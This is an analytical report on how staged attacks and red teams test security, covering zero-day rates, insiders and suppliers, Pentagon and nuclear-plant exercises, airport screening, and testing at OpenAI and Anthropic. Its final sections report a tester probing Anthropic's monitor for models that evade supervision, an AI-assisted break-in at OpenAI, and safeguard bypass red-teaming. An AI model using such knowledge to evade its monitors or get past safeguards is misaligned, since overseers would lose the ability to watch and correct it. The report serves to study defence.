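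The Harvard rate probably misses some rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out. Records can also be incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The rate also depends on the method of counting. In the conference talk *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr, Ablon and colleagues gave the rate for Chrome as 6.2 per cent, well below the 10.8 per cent in the revised paper.

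Nobody outside government knows which rate better fits a spy agency's stock. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered. They dropped the calculation from the revised version and wrote there that any account of the government's stock could only be an educated guess.

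Under either study's rate, a clean test result is weak evidence that a spy has no useful zero-day. Both studies describe what many outsiders found between them, so one team working for a few weeks would probably find far less. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a spy holds a zero-day that opens a path to an organisation's most valuable asset. Even if the testers could find as much as all those outsiders found in a year, a clean result would lower that chance only to about 49 per cent at RAND's rate, or 44 per cent at the rate for Android.

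AI has probably changed these rates. Both studies date from 2017, and Sperisen and colleagues found that by April 2026 AI had put offensive skills within reach of novices. Herr and colleagues describe rediscovery involving an earlier automated tool, Google's ClusterFuzz, which feeds Chrome junk data until it crashes. Outside researchers also reported some of the flaws it found. Herr and colleagues argue that attackers are more likely to have a tool if it is widely available. If thousands of people search the same software with similar AI models, they should find many of the same flaws, and a state's stock of flaws should become useless sooner.

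But states can also use AI to find replacements and to search code they have stolen. Popular open-source software should benefit most from public searches because anyone can examine it. An organisation's own private software benefits only if the organisation searches it. AI also makes it more realistic for testers to look for zero-days during a short test, though testers who use the same model as everyone else will tend to miss the same flaws. Repeating the 2017 studies would help show whether secret flaws no longer last as long.

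### Insiders, suppliers and signals

A state can bribe an employee, appeal to the employee's beliefs or make threats. Nevo doubts that a leading AI lab has even 50 employees who could each be trusted with 98 per cent confidence not to steal the model weights. If 50 such people had full access and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would steal the weights would be about 64 per cent. Testers are not allowed to blackmail anyone, so they cannot measure how many employees would give in. They can act as a dishonest employee to show how much one could take.

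Routes through suppliers are also hard to test, because an organisation can authorise an attack on itself but not on the companies it buys from. To test the route the SolarWinds intruders took, a customer would have needed SolarWinds' consent. Attackers may also tamper with hardware in a factory or in transit, before the buyer owns it. Testers who start work after the equipment arrives may have no untouched example to compare it with.

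Physical entry is easier to stage, at least for the military. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, describes nine missions in which teams tested the physical security of military sites. The teams found weaknesses at several sites that would let an intruder reach computer networks.

Signals intelligence is harder for most testers to collect. Nevo explains that an eavesdropper can work out secret information from a computer's electricity use, heat and noise. A spy service can also intercept the calls and messages of an organisation's staff for years and use them to plan a break-in. Private testers rarely have the equipment to do this, and the law generally forbids them to intercept other people's communications.

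Testers also have to avoid causing harm. A hospital cannot let them risk an outage, and a military command doesn't want an exercise to cripple its own network. DOT&E reports that commands remained cautious about staged effects that might disrupt training, although they allowed controlled, low-impact ones. Nevo wants testers to have as much freedom as possible but accepts that some attacks would be immoral to stage. These limits are reasonable, but they mean that the tests don't represent attackers who don't care what damage they cause.

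### Copying the attackers who got caught

Adversary emulation does not close these gaps, because it leaves out activity that nobody has detected. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) gives some idea of how much it misses. The researchers searched old antivirus records for malicious files that exploited known flaws, and checked whether any had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as zero-days used in attacks. An emulation team relying on the existing record would therefore have known of only seven. The typical attack lasted 312 days. Even the list of 18 omits flaws that were still secret, because the researchers could search only for disclosed flaws.

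The same bias affects the rest of an attacker's behaviour. Suppose a spy service has a careless team and a careful team, and each carries out ten operations. Victims detect eight of the careless team's operations and one of the careful team's. Someone who picked one of the nine detected operations at random to copy would choose a careless one eight times out of nine, although half of all the operations were careful. Defenders who learned to stop the copied attacks would have prepared mostly for the team they could already catch.

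### What the Pentagon reports about its own red teams

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has reported for years that the department's red teams fall short at imitating hostile states, though they ought to be among the best at it. ExecutiveGov reported that the office, after more than 50 assessments, found that a gap remained between the red teams and advanced attackers. Breaking Defense (2022) quoted a later report that listed the most frequent problems, including too little time on the network, limited tools and unrealistic rules of engagement. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2022 report that shortages of resources and staff still limited tests against teams portraying nation-states. According to DefenseScoop's *Rapid loss of talent contributing to DOD cyber shortfalls*, the office blamed wider weaknesses in the Pentagon's cyber defences on the loss of skilled people to private industry.

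The annual report published in March 2026 describes some progress. Red teams ran six long campaigns, which gave them more time on networks than a single exercise does. They used access gained in one part of the world to prepare attacks in another, as a real adversary might. But DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same report, calls for more red teams and says they must be fully staffed and trained. To help defend against advanced states, testers also need more expertise in cloud systems, unusual network protocols, equipment that exchanges data by radio, and the use of AI in attack and defence.

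DOT&E also observed that red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access, and it called for better-resourced teams. Networks may have become more secure, or the testers may have fallen behind. The commands' detailed results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation matters more, and therefore cannot assume that a foreign state is having the same difficulty.

The report's good news about the Navy is also hard to interpret. Ships reported more incidents when red teams attacked them, which DOT&E attributes to an embedded team of defenders and to response plans the defenders circulated before each assessment. But a crew that has just received a response plan is probably more alert than usual.

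Fewer people now check whether tests are demanding enough. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the testing office in 2025. GAO found that some of the remaining staff now oversee more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. These staff oversee tests instead of carrying them out, so the cuts do not directly weaken the red teams. The office plans to study which skills the Pentagon's wider testing workforce lacks.

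### Giving testers what a spy could obtain

The main reply to all these objections is that an organisation can give testers what a state would have obtained for itself. Nevo agrees that no test can realistically match the resources of the most capable states, but argues that these privileges can represent them at a much lower cost. The team might start with login details that a capable attacker could have stolen. It might also receive an explanation of how the security works, which could save months of study. It might get a few "cards" that each stand for a zero-day. When the team reaches a system it cannot break into, it can play a card and continue as if it had succeeded.

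Nevo adds that a defender who loses may not object afterwards that a real attacker would have lacked these privileges. The organisation granted them because it believed a more capable attacker could get them too. Under this rule, the weapons officials who complained to GAO about testers' access would have had to dispute each privilege before the test. The rule also helps with Herley's problem of claims that nobody can refute, because the defender cannot change the description of the attacker after losing.

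Privileges can stand in for much of what testers lack, but each one leaves something unknown:

| What a state may have | What testers can receive instead | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Years to study the target | An explanation of how its security works | Whether a brief opening will appear in those years |
| Zero-days | Cards | Whether the attacker has a suitable flaw, and whether using it would raise an alarm |
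| A recruited employee | An employee's account | Whether anyone would agree to help, and whether colleagues would notice |
| Control of a supplier | The supplier's access to the organisation | How well the supplier protects itself |
| Intercepted communications | Login details of the kind a spy might intercept | What a spy could actually intercept |

A test that gives the team access at the start can show what an attacker could do with that access, but not how likely an attacker is to gain it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team starting with one employee's access reaches the asset in 80 per cent of attempts. If a spy has a 5 per cent chance of gaining such access in a year, the yearly chance of theft by this route is 4 per cent. If the spy's chance is 50 per cent, it is 40 per cent. The test helps to estimate the 80 per cent, but the organisation has to estimate the spy's chance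 of gaining access from other sources, probably intelligence about attackers, which is biased towards those who got caught.

An organisation can often act without that number. If one stolen password leads straight to its most valuable asset, it should probably fix the problem however likely the theft is. Giving the test team privileges at the start also makes a clean result more informative. An ordinary team might spend its whole contract trying to get through the outer defences and never test the inner ones. If a team that starts inside fails, that is better evidence that the inner defences work, because it has been testing them since the first day.

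If the team had a card for every obstacle, its win would be predictable. Nevo's example has three cards, but the right number depends on the attacker the organisation has in mind. If a team needs all three to win, it has shown that security is inadequate against an attacker with three suitable zero-days, but not that a criminal gang with none would succeed.

Playing a card also carries none of the risks of using a real zero-day, which might crash a machine or leave traces that an alert analyst would notice. Somebody has to decide whether the defenders would have seen anything, and if the answer is always no, the exercise will make attackers seem stealthier than they are.

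Privileges cannot make up for a poor team. Nevo also wants testers to have talent, plenty of time and money, and skills ranging from computing to physical entry and dealing with people. A company cannot conclude from a 30-minute hacking attempt that it is safe from Russia for the next five years. Without a capable and well-resourced team, the exercise may only create a false sense of security.

### When testers have no reason to hide

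Nevo has heard organisations say that their testers always get in but that the defenders always detect them. These testers may be easy to detect, because clients often judge testers by how far they get, which gives them little reason to move slowly or cover their tracks. Suppose a company's defenders notice 90 per cent of intruders who make no effort to hide and 20 per cent of those who do. If its testers never try to hide, the company will see nine detections in ten exercises and may expect to catch nine spies in ten, when it would catch only two.

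Nevo therefore argues that testers' pay should depend partly on whether they succeed, and that they need an incentive to stay undetected. The security team should not receive reports of what the testers are doing. If the results are meant to reassure a government or the public, Nevo would also require an outside team, because they have little reason to trust a company's own employees who say it is secure.

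Testers who try to stay hidden work more slowly and will probably find fewer flaws in the same time. An organisation that mainly wants a list of things to repair may reasonably prefer a noisy team, but detecting such a team deserves little credit. If its defenders miss even a noisy team, as those at the federal agency did, they would probably also miss a spy who was trying to hide.

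## What have nuclear and airport security learned from staged attacks?

US regulators began staging attacks on nuclear plants and airports more than twenty years before the Bank of England started CBEST, its programme in which outside testers attack banks. Real attacks on a reactor or an airliner are rare, and one success could kill many people, so neither field can wait to learn from breaches. Some of the staged attacks led to better security, but others produced unreliable figures.

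### Deciding which attackers count

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, uses an official statement called the design basis threat to tell each plant what sort of attack it must be able to defeat. The statement sets the maximum number of attackers, their training, and the weapons and tactics they could use, and it also covers insiders. The details are secret, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) describes its history. The NRC first issued it in 1977, added vehicle bombs in 1993 after the first attack on the World Trade Center, and published a revised version in 2003.

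Setting the attackers' capabilities in advance prevents some of the arguments about realism that followed tests of American weapons. If the attackers stayed within the design basis threat, the operator of a plant that lost to them cannot say that they were too strong.

The NRC described the 2003 version of the threat as the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law, which is not the same as the worst that terrorists could do. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, notes that the agency never required defences against attacks by jets or drones. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long pressed for stricter rules. A plant could therefore pass every test and still be vulnerable to an attack that the NRC had decided to leave out of the threat.

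### How a mock attack works

The NRC calls its mock attacks force-on-force exercises. According to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, inspectors first study the plant's defences and rehearse attacks on a model of the site. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force carries out the scenarios with simulated weapons, while a second team of guards continues to protect the plant.

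The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. The NRC rates the exercise as effective if the plant carries out its protective strategy successfully, ineffective if it does not, and marginal if the attackers destroy only part of a target set. It rates the exercise as indeterminate if something distorted the result too badly to interpret.

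After losing to a staged attack, a plant adds temporary protection where necessary and works on a permanent repair. It also receives a formal finding, but for every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 the finding was of "very low" security significance, the lowest grade. Once the plant has corrected the problem, the NRC takes no further action.

In 2025, the NRC held 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel facility. It rated 30 as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective, a failure rate of 6 per cent. From 2018 to 2025, it rated eight exercises as ineffective.

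### Failure rates in the 1990s

Plants did much worse in the first version of the programme, which began in 1991. By 1998, according to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 of 68 plants, and 27 of them (47 per cent) had failed to stop the mock attackers. GAO later reviewed the reports on all 80 evaluations from 1991 to 2001, and its figures add up to 29 failures, or 36 per cent. Subtracting Lyman's count from GAO's leaves only two failures in the last 23 evaluations. Plants may have improved quickly, or the two counts may have defined failure differently.

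GAO also found that the tests were easier than they should have been. It compared them with exercises at sites belonging to the Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for making nuclear weapons:

| | Nuclear plants, 1991 to 2001 | DOE sites, around 2003 | Nuclear plants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | About every eight years | Every year, under DOE's rules | Every three years |
| Who attacked | Off-duty guards, guards from other plants, and managers | A trained team of guards from all DOE sites | A mock adversary force that the NRC provides |
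| Simulated gunfire | Mostly rubber guns | Usually lasers that register hits | Electronic equipment |
| How much of the official threat | Never all of it | All of it, and often more | As much as practicable, by law |

Lyman remembers the NRC providing the attackers in the 1990s too, but GAO's description seems more reliable on this point because it is based on a review of every report.

The plants had up to a year's notice, and many used it to strengthen their defences. GAO found records of extra guards, training or barriers in 45 of the 80 evaluations. The attackers won at least once in 22 per cent of those 45, compared with 54 per cent of the other 35. But an NRC official told GAO that the reports had omitted many of the extra guards, and that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the plant's security plan required. If so, at least seven of the 35 evaluations with no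 recorded additions also had extra guards. Failure rates on a normal day were probably higher than the published ones.

The old and new rates also measure different things. In the 1990s, a plant failed an evaluation if it lost any of several exercises, while the 2025 rate is the share of individual exercises lost. The security manager at the San Onofre plant in California said the NRC might run five or six scenarios there. A plant with an independent 12 per cent chance of losing each exercise would lose at least one of five exercises 47 per cent of the time. The fall from 47 per cent to 6 per cent may therefore be closer to a fall from 12 per cent to 6 per cent in the share of exercises lost. Plants have probably improved more than that, because the attackers are now better trained and the official threat is tougher. Even Lyman, who is highly critical of the NRC, says performance has improved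 significantly.

The official who ran the earlier programme told GAO that it never tested the full threat because the attackers would have won too often and the programme might not have survived. The fear was reasonable, since the NRC did cancel the mock attacks in September 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998) reported that the agency blamed its shrinking budget, while some of its own security experts accused it of giving in to the industry. Preparing for an evaluation could cost a plant between $140,000 and $800,000. A week after the article appeared, NRC (1998) announced that the programme would resume immediately.

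### Complying with the plan and losing the battle

Until then, the NRC had little power to make plants fix the weaknesses that the exercises revealed. Gillespie, Ten Eyck and Beach examined four NRC employees' objections to the cancellation in *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View*. The panel found that inspectors could take action against a plant only if it broke its approved security plan. Most plants followed their plans but could not necessarily show that they could defeat the design basis threat. The panel recommended stopping the exercises until the NRC had resolved this inconsistency.

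Because the extra measures were voluntary, a plant could drop them once the inspectors had left. Security managers told David Orrik, who directed the exercises, that they could not justify some of their spending without the prospect of another visit. The next visit was about eight years away, so it was a weak incentive. DOE also let its sites strengthen their defences before a test, but it required them to keep the improvements and sent inspectors back to check. Advance preparation matters less under that rule because it becomes part of the site's normal security.

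In 2005, Congress passed a law requiring exercises at least every three years. The law also requires the NRC to limit any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

### Dropping the pass mark

The NRC is now moving back towards tests that the plants run themselves. In April 2026, its commissioners approved the changes described in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). The NRC will describe exercises as a way to learn and correct weaknesses, and plants may play a larger part in writing the scenarios. After the three-year cycle that ends in 2028, the NRC plans only to observe a single exercise run by each plant.

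King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, explains the case for removing the labels "effective" and "ineffective". The labels encouraged plants to treat exercises as contests and argue over the scenarios, and interruptions and simulated weapons could distort the outcome. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), an NRC official said that the plants' knowledge of their own sites would make the scenarios more realistic. CBEST is a good precedent for removing the labels because it has no pass mark either, but its tests of banks still use outside attackers.

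King also warns that scenario quality may vary, that the public may doubt the tests' independence, and that plants may seem less accountable if losing no longer counts as a violation. The staff paper did not propose the later move to observing plant-run exercises. Lyman calls that move legally dubious. Decades earlier, Orrik dismissed a similar industry proposal as rubber-stamping.

Outsiders will also lose evidence, because the NRC's annual report to Congress will no longer give formal outcomes, so nobody will be able to extend the series of failure rates. The commissioners told staff to respond promptly if plants' performance declines, but a decline will be harder to see without a consistent measure.

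The commissioners also rejected King's recommendation of two exercises per inspection and kept the number at one. If a plant would lose 30 per cent of exercises and the results are independent, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing in an inspection with one exercise and a 51 per cent chance of losing at least once in an inspection with two.

### Guards who knew what was coming

Tests at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, a DOE site that stores enriched uranium and makes parts for nuclear weapons, show why defenders should not help plan mock attacks on themselves. On 26 June 2003, the site's guards faced four such attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

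The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two guards had watched simulations of all four staged attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspector general still judged the results tainted and unreliable. Wackenhut, which supplied the guards, had also helped to plan the tests.

Investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s, such as learning in advance which building and wall the attackers would choose. Others said guards had disabled the sensors that register laser hits, for instance by putting the batteries in backwards. The inspector general found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and two employees named by witnesses denied the allegations.

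The manager noticed the problem only because somebody had written down a prediction before the test. If the simulations had predicted four wins, the result would have looked normal despite the leak. The mismatch could not prove that anyone had cheated, since the model might have been wrong, but it gave the manager a reason to check.

Real intruders entered the Y-12 site on 28 July 2012. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) blamed several failures, including inept responses to alarms and poor maintenance of critical equipment. A scheduled mock attack is a poor test of alarm response or maintenance, because the guards taking part know an attack is coming.

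DOE sent inspectors the following month, and one of them found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard supervisor's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that supervisors had circulated the questions and answers widely. The supervisors said they had thought these were training material, which the inspector general did not find credible. The contractors had received the test because federal officials often knew too little about guard operations to review it themselves. Overseers who depend on the defender's expertise will find it hard to keep a test secret from the defender.

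### Mock bombs at airports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a covert testing team in 1990, after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight members tried to get mock bombs and weapons past security at airports in the United States and abroad, hiding the bombs as a terrorist might. Local FAA offices ran their own tests, but they placed the mock bombs where an X-ray operator would easily see them, partly out of fairness to the airlines.

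The team reported high failure rates throughout its existence. In 1996, it planned to send 60 suitcases containing mock bombs through screening at Frankfurt. Screeners missed the first 13, so the FAA paused the test to let the American airlines there improve. When the test resumed a few months later, screeners missed another 18, and the FAA ended it. If screeners had even a 10 per cent chance of spotting each bomb, they would miss 31 in a row only about 4 per cent of the time.

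The result still did not show why screeners had missed the bags. The Transportation Department's inspector general pointed to X-ray machines that produced poor black-and-white images, while Bogdan Dzakovic, a member of the team, blamed inattentive operators. The FAA had expected a bad result and wanted to use the figures to persuade Congress to pay for better machines. It also used images of the missed bags to train screeners. Even a test that screeners are expected to fail can therefore be useful if someone has decided beforehand how to use the result.

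Usually, nobody had acted on the covert team's findings. Dzakovic alleged that managers had deliberately suppressed them. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, reported that the inspector general had found gross mismanagement but no deliberate cover-up. FAA headquarters sometimes fined airlines or sent them letters requiring corrections, but it did not routinely show the letters to the local offices that were supposed to follow up, and it did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems. The covert team's job did not include follow-up tests. The head of the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport screening after the attacks of September 2001, described the old system as "sending reports to headquarters that were never acted upon".

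The FAA also weakened some of its tests by announcing them. In 1999, the team's manager ordered it to warn local FAA officials before testing bomb-detection machines, saying that unannounced visits wasted money because the machines were often out of service or had no trained operator. But those visits had exposed an important weakness, since machines in that state can't be relied on to detect bombs. In *The Paul Revere Forum*, Dzakovic recalls that the machines caught every mock bomb on the next two trips, and that detection fell back to its usual low level once the warnings stopped. This is one person's account of two trips, but it fits what the manager said about the machines.

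In 2015, screeners reportedly still missed 67 of 70 mock bombs and weapons in tests by the Department of Homeland Security. Power Magazine contrasted this failure rate, which it gave as 95 per cent, with the nuclear plants' much better results, but acknowledged that the tests differed. The nuclear guards knew that an exercise was coming, whereas screeners in a covert test do not know which passenger is the tester. Without details of how well the testers hid the items, the figure also cannot show whether screening had improved since the 1990s.

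### How far the lessons carry over to computer networks

A guard force faces attackers who must come in person, and it knows within hours whether it has stopped them. Testers can stage nearly all of such an attack. But someone who breaks into a computer network can try repeatedly from another country and stay hidden for years, so a regulator that copied the NRC's ratings for network security would also have to measure whether the defenders noticed the intrusion.

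Test results also go out of date faster for networks than for physical sites. Fences and guard posts change slowly, though staffing can fall soon after a test, as it did at the plants of the 1990s. A company that updates its software every week makes about 156 changes between tests three years apart. If each change had an independent 1 per cent chance of opening a new path to the company's most valuable asset, the chance that at least one had done so before the next test would be 79 per cent.

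The description of the attacker would need frequent revision too. The NRC left its design basis threat unchanged from 1977 to 1993, and again for the next ten years. Sperisen and colleagues found that hackers' abilities now change much faster than that.

Nuclear plants already have trouble with cybersecurity. It accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, although these came from inspections against the NRC's rules, not from staged attacks. The NRC is nevertheless changing these inspections from every two years to every three because it says plants now comply better. King concedes that this could delay the discovery of weaknesses that plants miss.

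Airport screening is more like espionage, because screeners may never learn that they missed an item. Covert testers know how many items they sent through, so they can calculate the share that screeners caught. Threat hunters can rarely do the same for intruders. But an airport can repeat its test many times in a week, while a red team exercise against a large organisation takes months. At one exercise a year, a company would need seventy years to collect as many results as Homeland Security had in 2015, and by then it would have replaced the network that the first exercises tested.

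## What is publicly known about security tests at frontier AI labs?

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have published much less about staged attacks on their own systems than regulators have about those on nuclear sites and banks. OpenAI has named a company that stages attacks on it but has not published the results. Much of the public evidence about Anthropic comes from its own risk report and from reviewers with limited access. Anthropic says it could not reliably stop the most capable states. It is much harder to tell which weaker attackers either company could stop.

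### OpenAI's hired attackers

In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* announced a partnership with SpecterOps, a security company that stages realistic attacks on OpenAI's office systems, cloud computing and live services. OpenAI describes the assessments as continuous and wants them to reveal weaknesses and improve how its staff detect and respond to intruders.

Continuous testing is more likely than a twelve-week exercise to be under way when a brief weakness appears. Including all three environments also matters, because an intruder may start on an employee's laptop and end up somewhere far more sensitive. But in its announcement, OpenAI did not say whether the testers had to try for the model weights, what access they started with or whether the defenders knew about them. It also did not say how often the testers got in or whether anyone noticed. OpenAI could have published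 the same announcement whether its testers always succeeded or always failed, so the announcement is evidence that OpenAI pays for tests but not that its security is adequate.

SpecterOps (2026) has confirmed the relationship, listing OpenAI among the organisations where it has worked with red teams and defenders. It did so while announcing that OpenAI had chosen it for a programme that gives approved defenders access to models with advanced hacking skills. SpecterOps therefore gets useful technology from a client it tests. This gives outsiders one more reason to want results, as with the banks that choose and pay their own testers, though it doesn't mean that SpecterOps goes easy on OpenAI.

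OpenAI also arranges red teaming that concerns misuse of its models rather than theft of the weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes outside teams that try to get past all of the company's safety mitigations, as a determined and well-resourced adversary might. Those mitigations stop customers from misusing the models, for example by blocking a model's answer.

Some of OpenAI's security testing happens before its software goes into use. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman explains that the company's models check changes to its code, look for flaws and help developers fix them. He wants this to catch real flaws without giving staff too many reports to check by hand. Checking code should make a red team's job harder, but it can't replace the red team, which also looks for exposed passwords, insecure settings and alarms that nobody answers.

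### A break-in by invitation

OpenAI also runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. In March 2025, it raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. A thief could gain far more, since training GPT-4 alone cost 780 times that amount by RAND's figures. A bounty can attract honest researchers without matching a criminal's profit, but it won't persuade everyone who finds a flaw to report it.

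If a bounty programme received no serious reports, outsiders would not know how many skilled people had looked or for how long. OpenAI has had a successful break-in, which is much easier to interpret than an absence of reports.

In September 2026, CBS News reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). Rao (2026) reported that the effort was part of a bug-hunting programme (*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*).

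The break-in shows that at least one path into OpenAI was open to a few people with a rival's model. Their resources were much closer to those of a small criminal group than to those of an intelligence service. OpenAI had announced its continuous staged attacks eighteen months earlier, but evidently still hadn't closed every path that outsiders could find. This doesn't prove that SpecterOps tested badly. The flaw may have been new, and in the university study described earlier, even the best of ten professionals found only about a quarter of the known flaws.

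What the break-in shows about the security of the model weights depends on what the researchers could have reached next. Labs have to connect their public services to the internet, but the weights should sit behind further defences. Breaking into an outer system therefore does not show that an attacker could copy the weights, just as CISA's red team took control of the federal agency's Solaris servers without gaining control of its Windows network. Nor does it show that the inner defences held, because they may never have been attacked.

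### What Anthropic's defences are for

Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI about which attackers it expects to stop. In May 2025, it adopted a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. This is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3, and it also covers misuse by customers. Anthropic described its security measures as protecting model weights against non-state attackers, and warned that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

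Anthropic published a fuller account, its *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, summarises the appendix on weight security. The ASL-3 protections are meant to protect against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They explicitly exclude sophisticated insiders and nation-states that combine new zero-days into a working attack. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop these attackers.

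This admission is more credible than a reassuring statement would be, because companies seldom have a reason to make their security sound worse than it is. Anthropic also names the attackers it expects to stop, as Herley recommends, so a theft by a criminal gang would disprove that claim.

RAND's SL3 partly overlaps with Anthropic's standard but is stricter about insiders. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated" insiders, so how far its standard falls short of SL3 depends partly on how many insiders count as sophisticated.

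The appendix lists ten measures, several of them aimed at a thief who is already inside:

- Limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems.
- Approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights.
- A list of approved programs, so that computers refuse to run others.
- Physical security keys for signing in.
- Checks that a device has authorisation to connect.
- Restrictions on where staff may store data in the cloud.
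- Hourly sign-ins for the most powerful cloud accounts.
- Separation between parts of the network.
- Central monitoring for unusual activity.
- Refusal of sensitive commands from unapproved locations.

The first measure relies on the size of the weights. If a model filled two terabytes and a thief could send out only ten megabits a second without tripping an alarm, copying it would take about eighteen days. Defenders would have time to notice if the limit covered every way out and somebody responded to the alarm, and a staged attack could test both conditions.

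Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten measures, but redacted the caveats from the public version and didn't identify the six measures. This is reasonable, because the caveats might help an attacker, but it means readers can't rely on any particular measure. If the caveats were distributed at random, the chance that neither the data limits nor the two-person rule had one would be about 13 per cent.

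Anthropic expects the task to become harder because it keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose own security varies, and because it thinks attackers will improve faster than defences. Its other precautions also make theft more attractive, because a rival that can no longer learn much by querying a model through an ordinary account has more to gain from stealing the model itself.

### A test of the monitoring, and a power to demand audits

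The blog post also mentions a staged attack with a published outcome, although the attack did not target the weights. In February and March 2026, an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own models' activity inside the company. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and the company had fixed some of them by August.

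One person found these weaknesses in three weeks, so a longer attack by a larger team would probably have found more. The result is also about a model that evades supervision, and an outsider breaking into the network would face different defences. Still, the published account includes the tester's employer, the length of the test, the target and the rough result, while OpenAI's announcement about SpecterOps includes only the tester and the target.

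The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's safety policy now lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help govern the company, demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The trust had not asked for one. An audit could show whether the report describes the ten measures accurately and whether the redacted caveats are serious. Auditors would not necessarily try to get past the measures, so a staged attack would still be needed even after a good audit.

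### Contractors inside a restricted model

Anthropic learned of one real case of unauthorised access through a tip from outside the company. According to The Next Web, it discovered in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had gained access to models that their work did not require. One was Claude Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The unauthorised access was possible for several weeks, including about two weeks for Mythos Preview.

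Anthropic ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of receiving a tip about it and closed the path the same day. The contractors may have had access for weeks before the tip arrived.

The contractors did not get the model weights or customers' data, and they did not enter Anthropic's core networks. They could use Mythos Preview only while they had access, whereas someone who had copied the weights could keep using it after Anthropic cut off that access. The incident is therefore evidence about how Anthropic controls and monitors access to its models, but only weak evidence about how it protects the weights.

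It also shows why the choice of targets matters so much in a test. The access ran through a supplier's systems, so a red team allowed to attack only Anthropic's own network could have worked for months without finding it. Around 50,000 people, vetted by the suppliers, had access to the platforms on which contractors give feedback to Anthropic's models. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of these suppliers. If each contractor independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the access, the chance that at least one of the 50,000 would do so would be more than 99 per cent.

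### Searches of old records

RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for frequent compromise assessments as well as staged attacks. Anthropic has published the results of two large searches of its own records. Neither was a compromise assessment, because the company was looking for misconduct by its models and misuse by contractors, not intruders in its network. The searches still show how the same problems of evidence arise at a lab.

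The first concerned the filters that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the contractors' platforms. The setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges, so nobody received a warning for eleven months. Anthropic had kept the transcripts and later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to examine what people had typed in about 133 million exchanges.

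Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red teaming of the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse. This result is more informative than CISA's clean result at the organisation with weak logs, because the relevant records existed. Its strength depends on how many harmful exchanges the model would have missed. Anthropic could estimate this by adding known harmful exchanges to the transcripts and counting how many the model flagged.

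Anthropic wrote that discovering the gap had made it think other similar problems were more likely to exist. Finding one fault that obscured its own traces is a good reason to expect more, even if a search for harm finds nothing.

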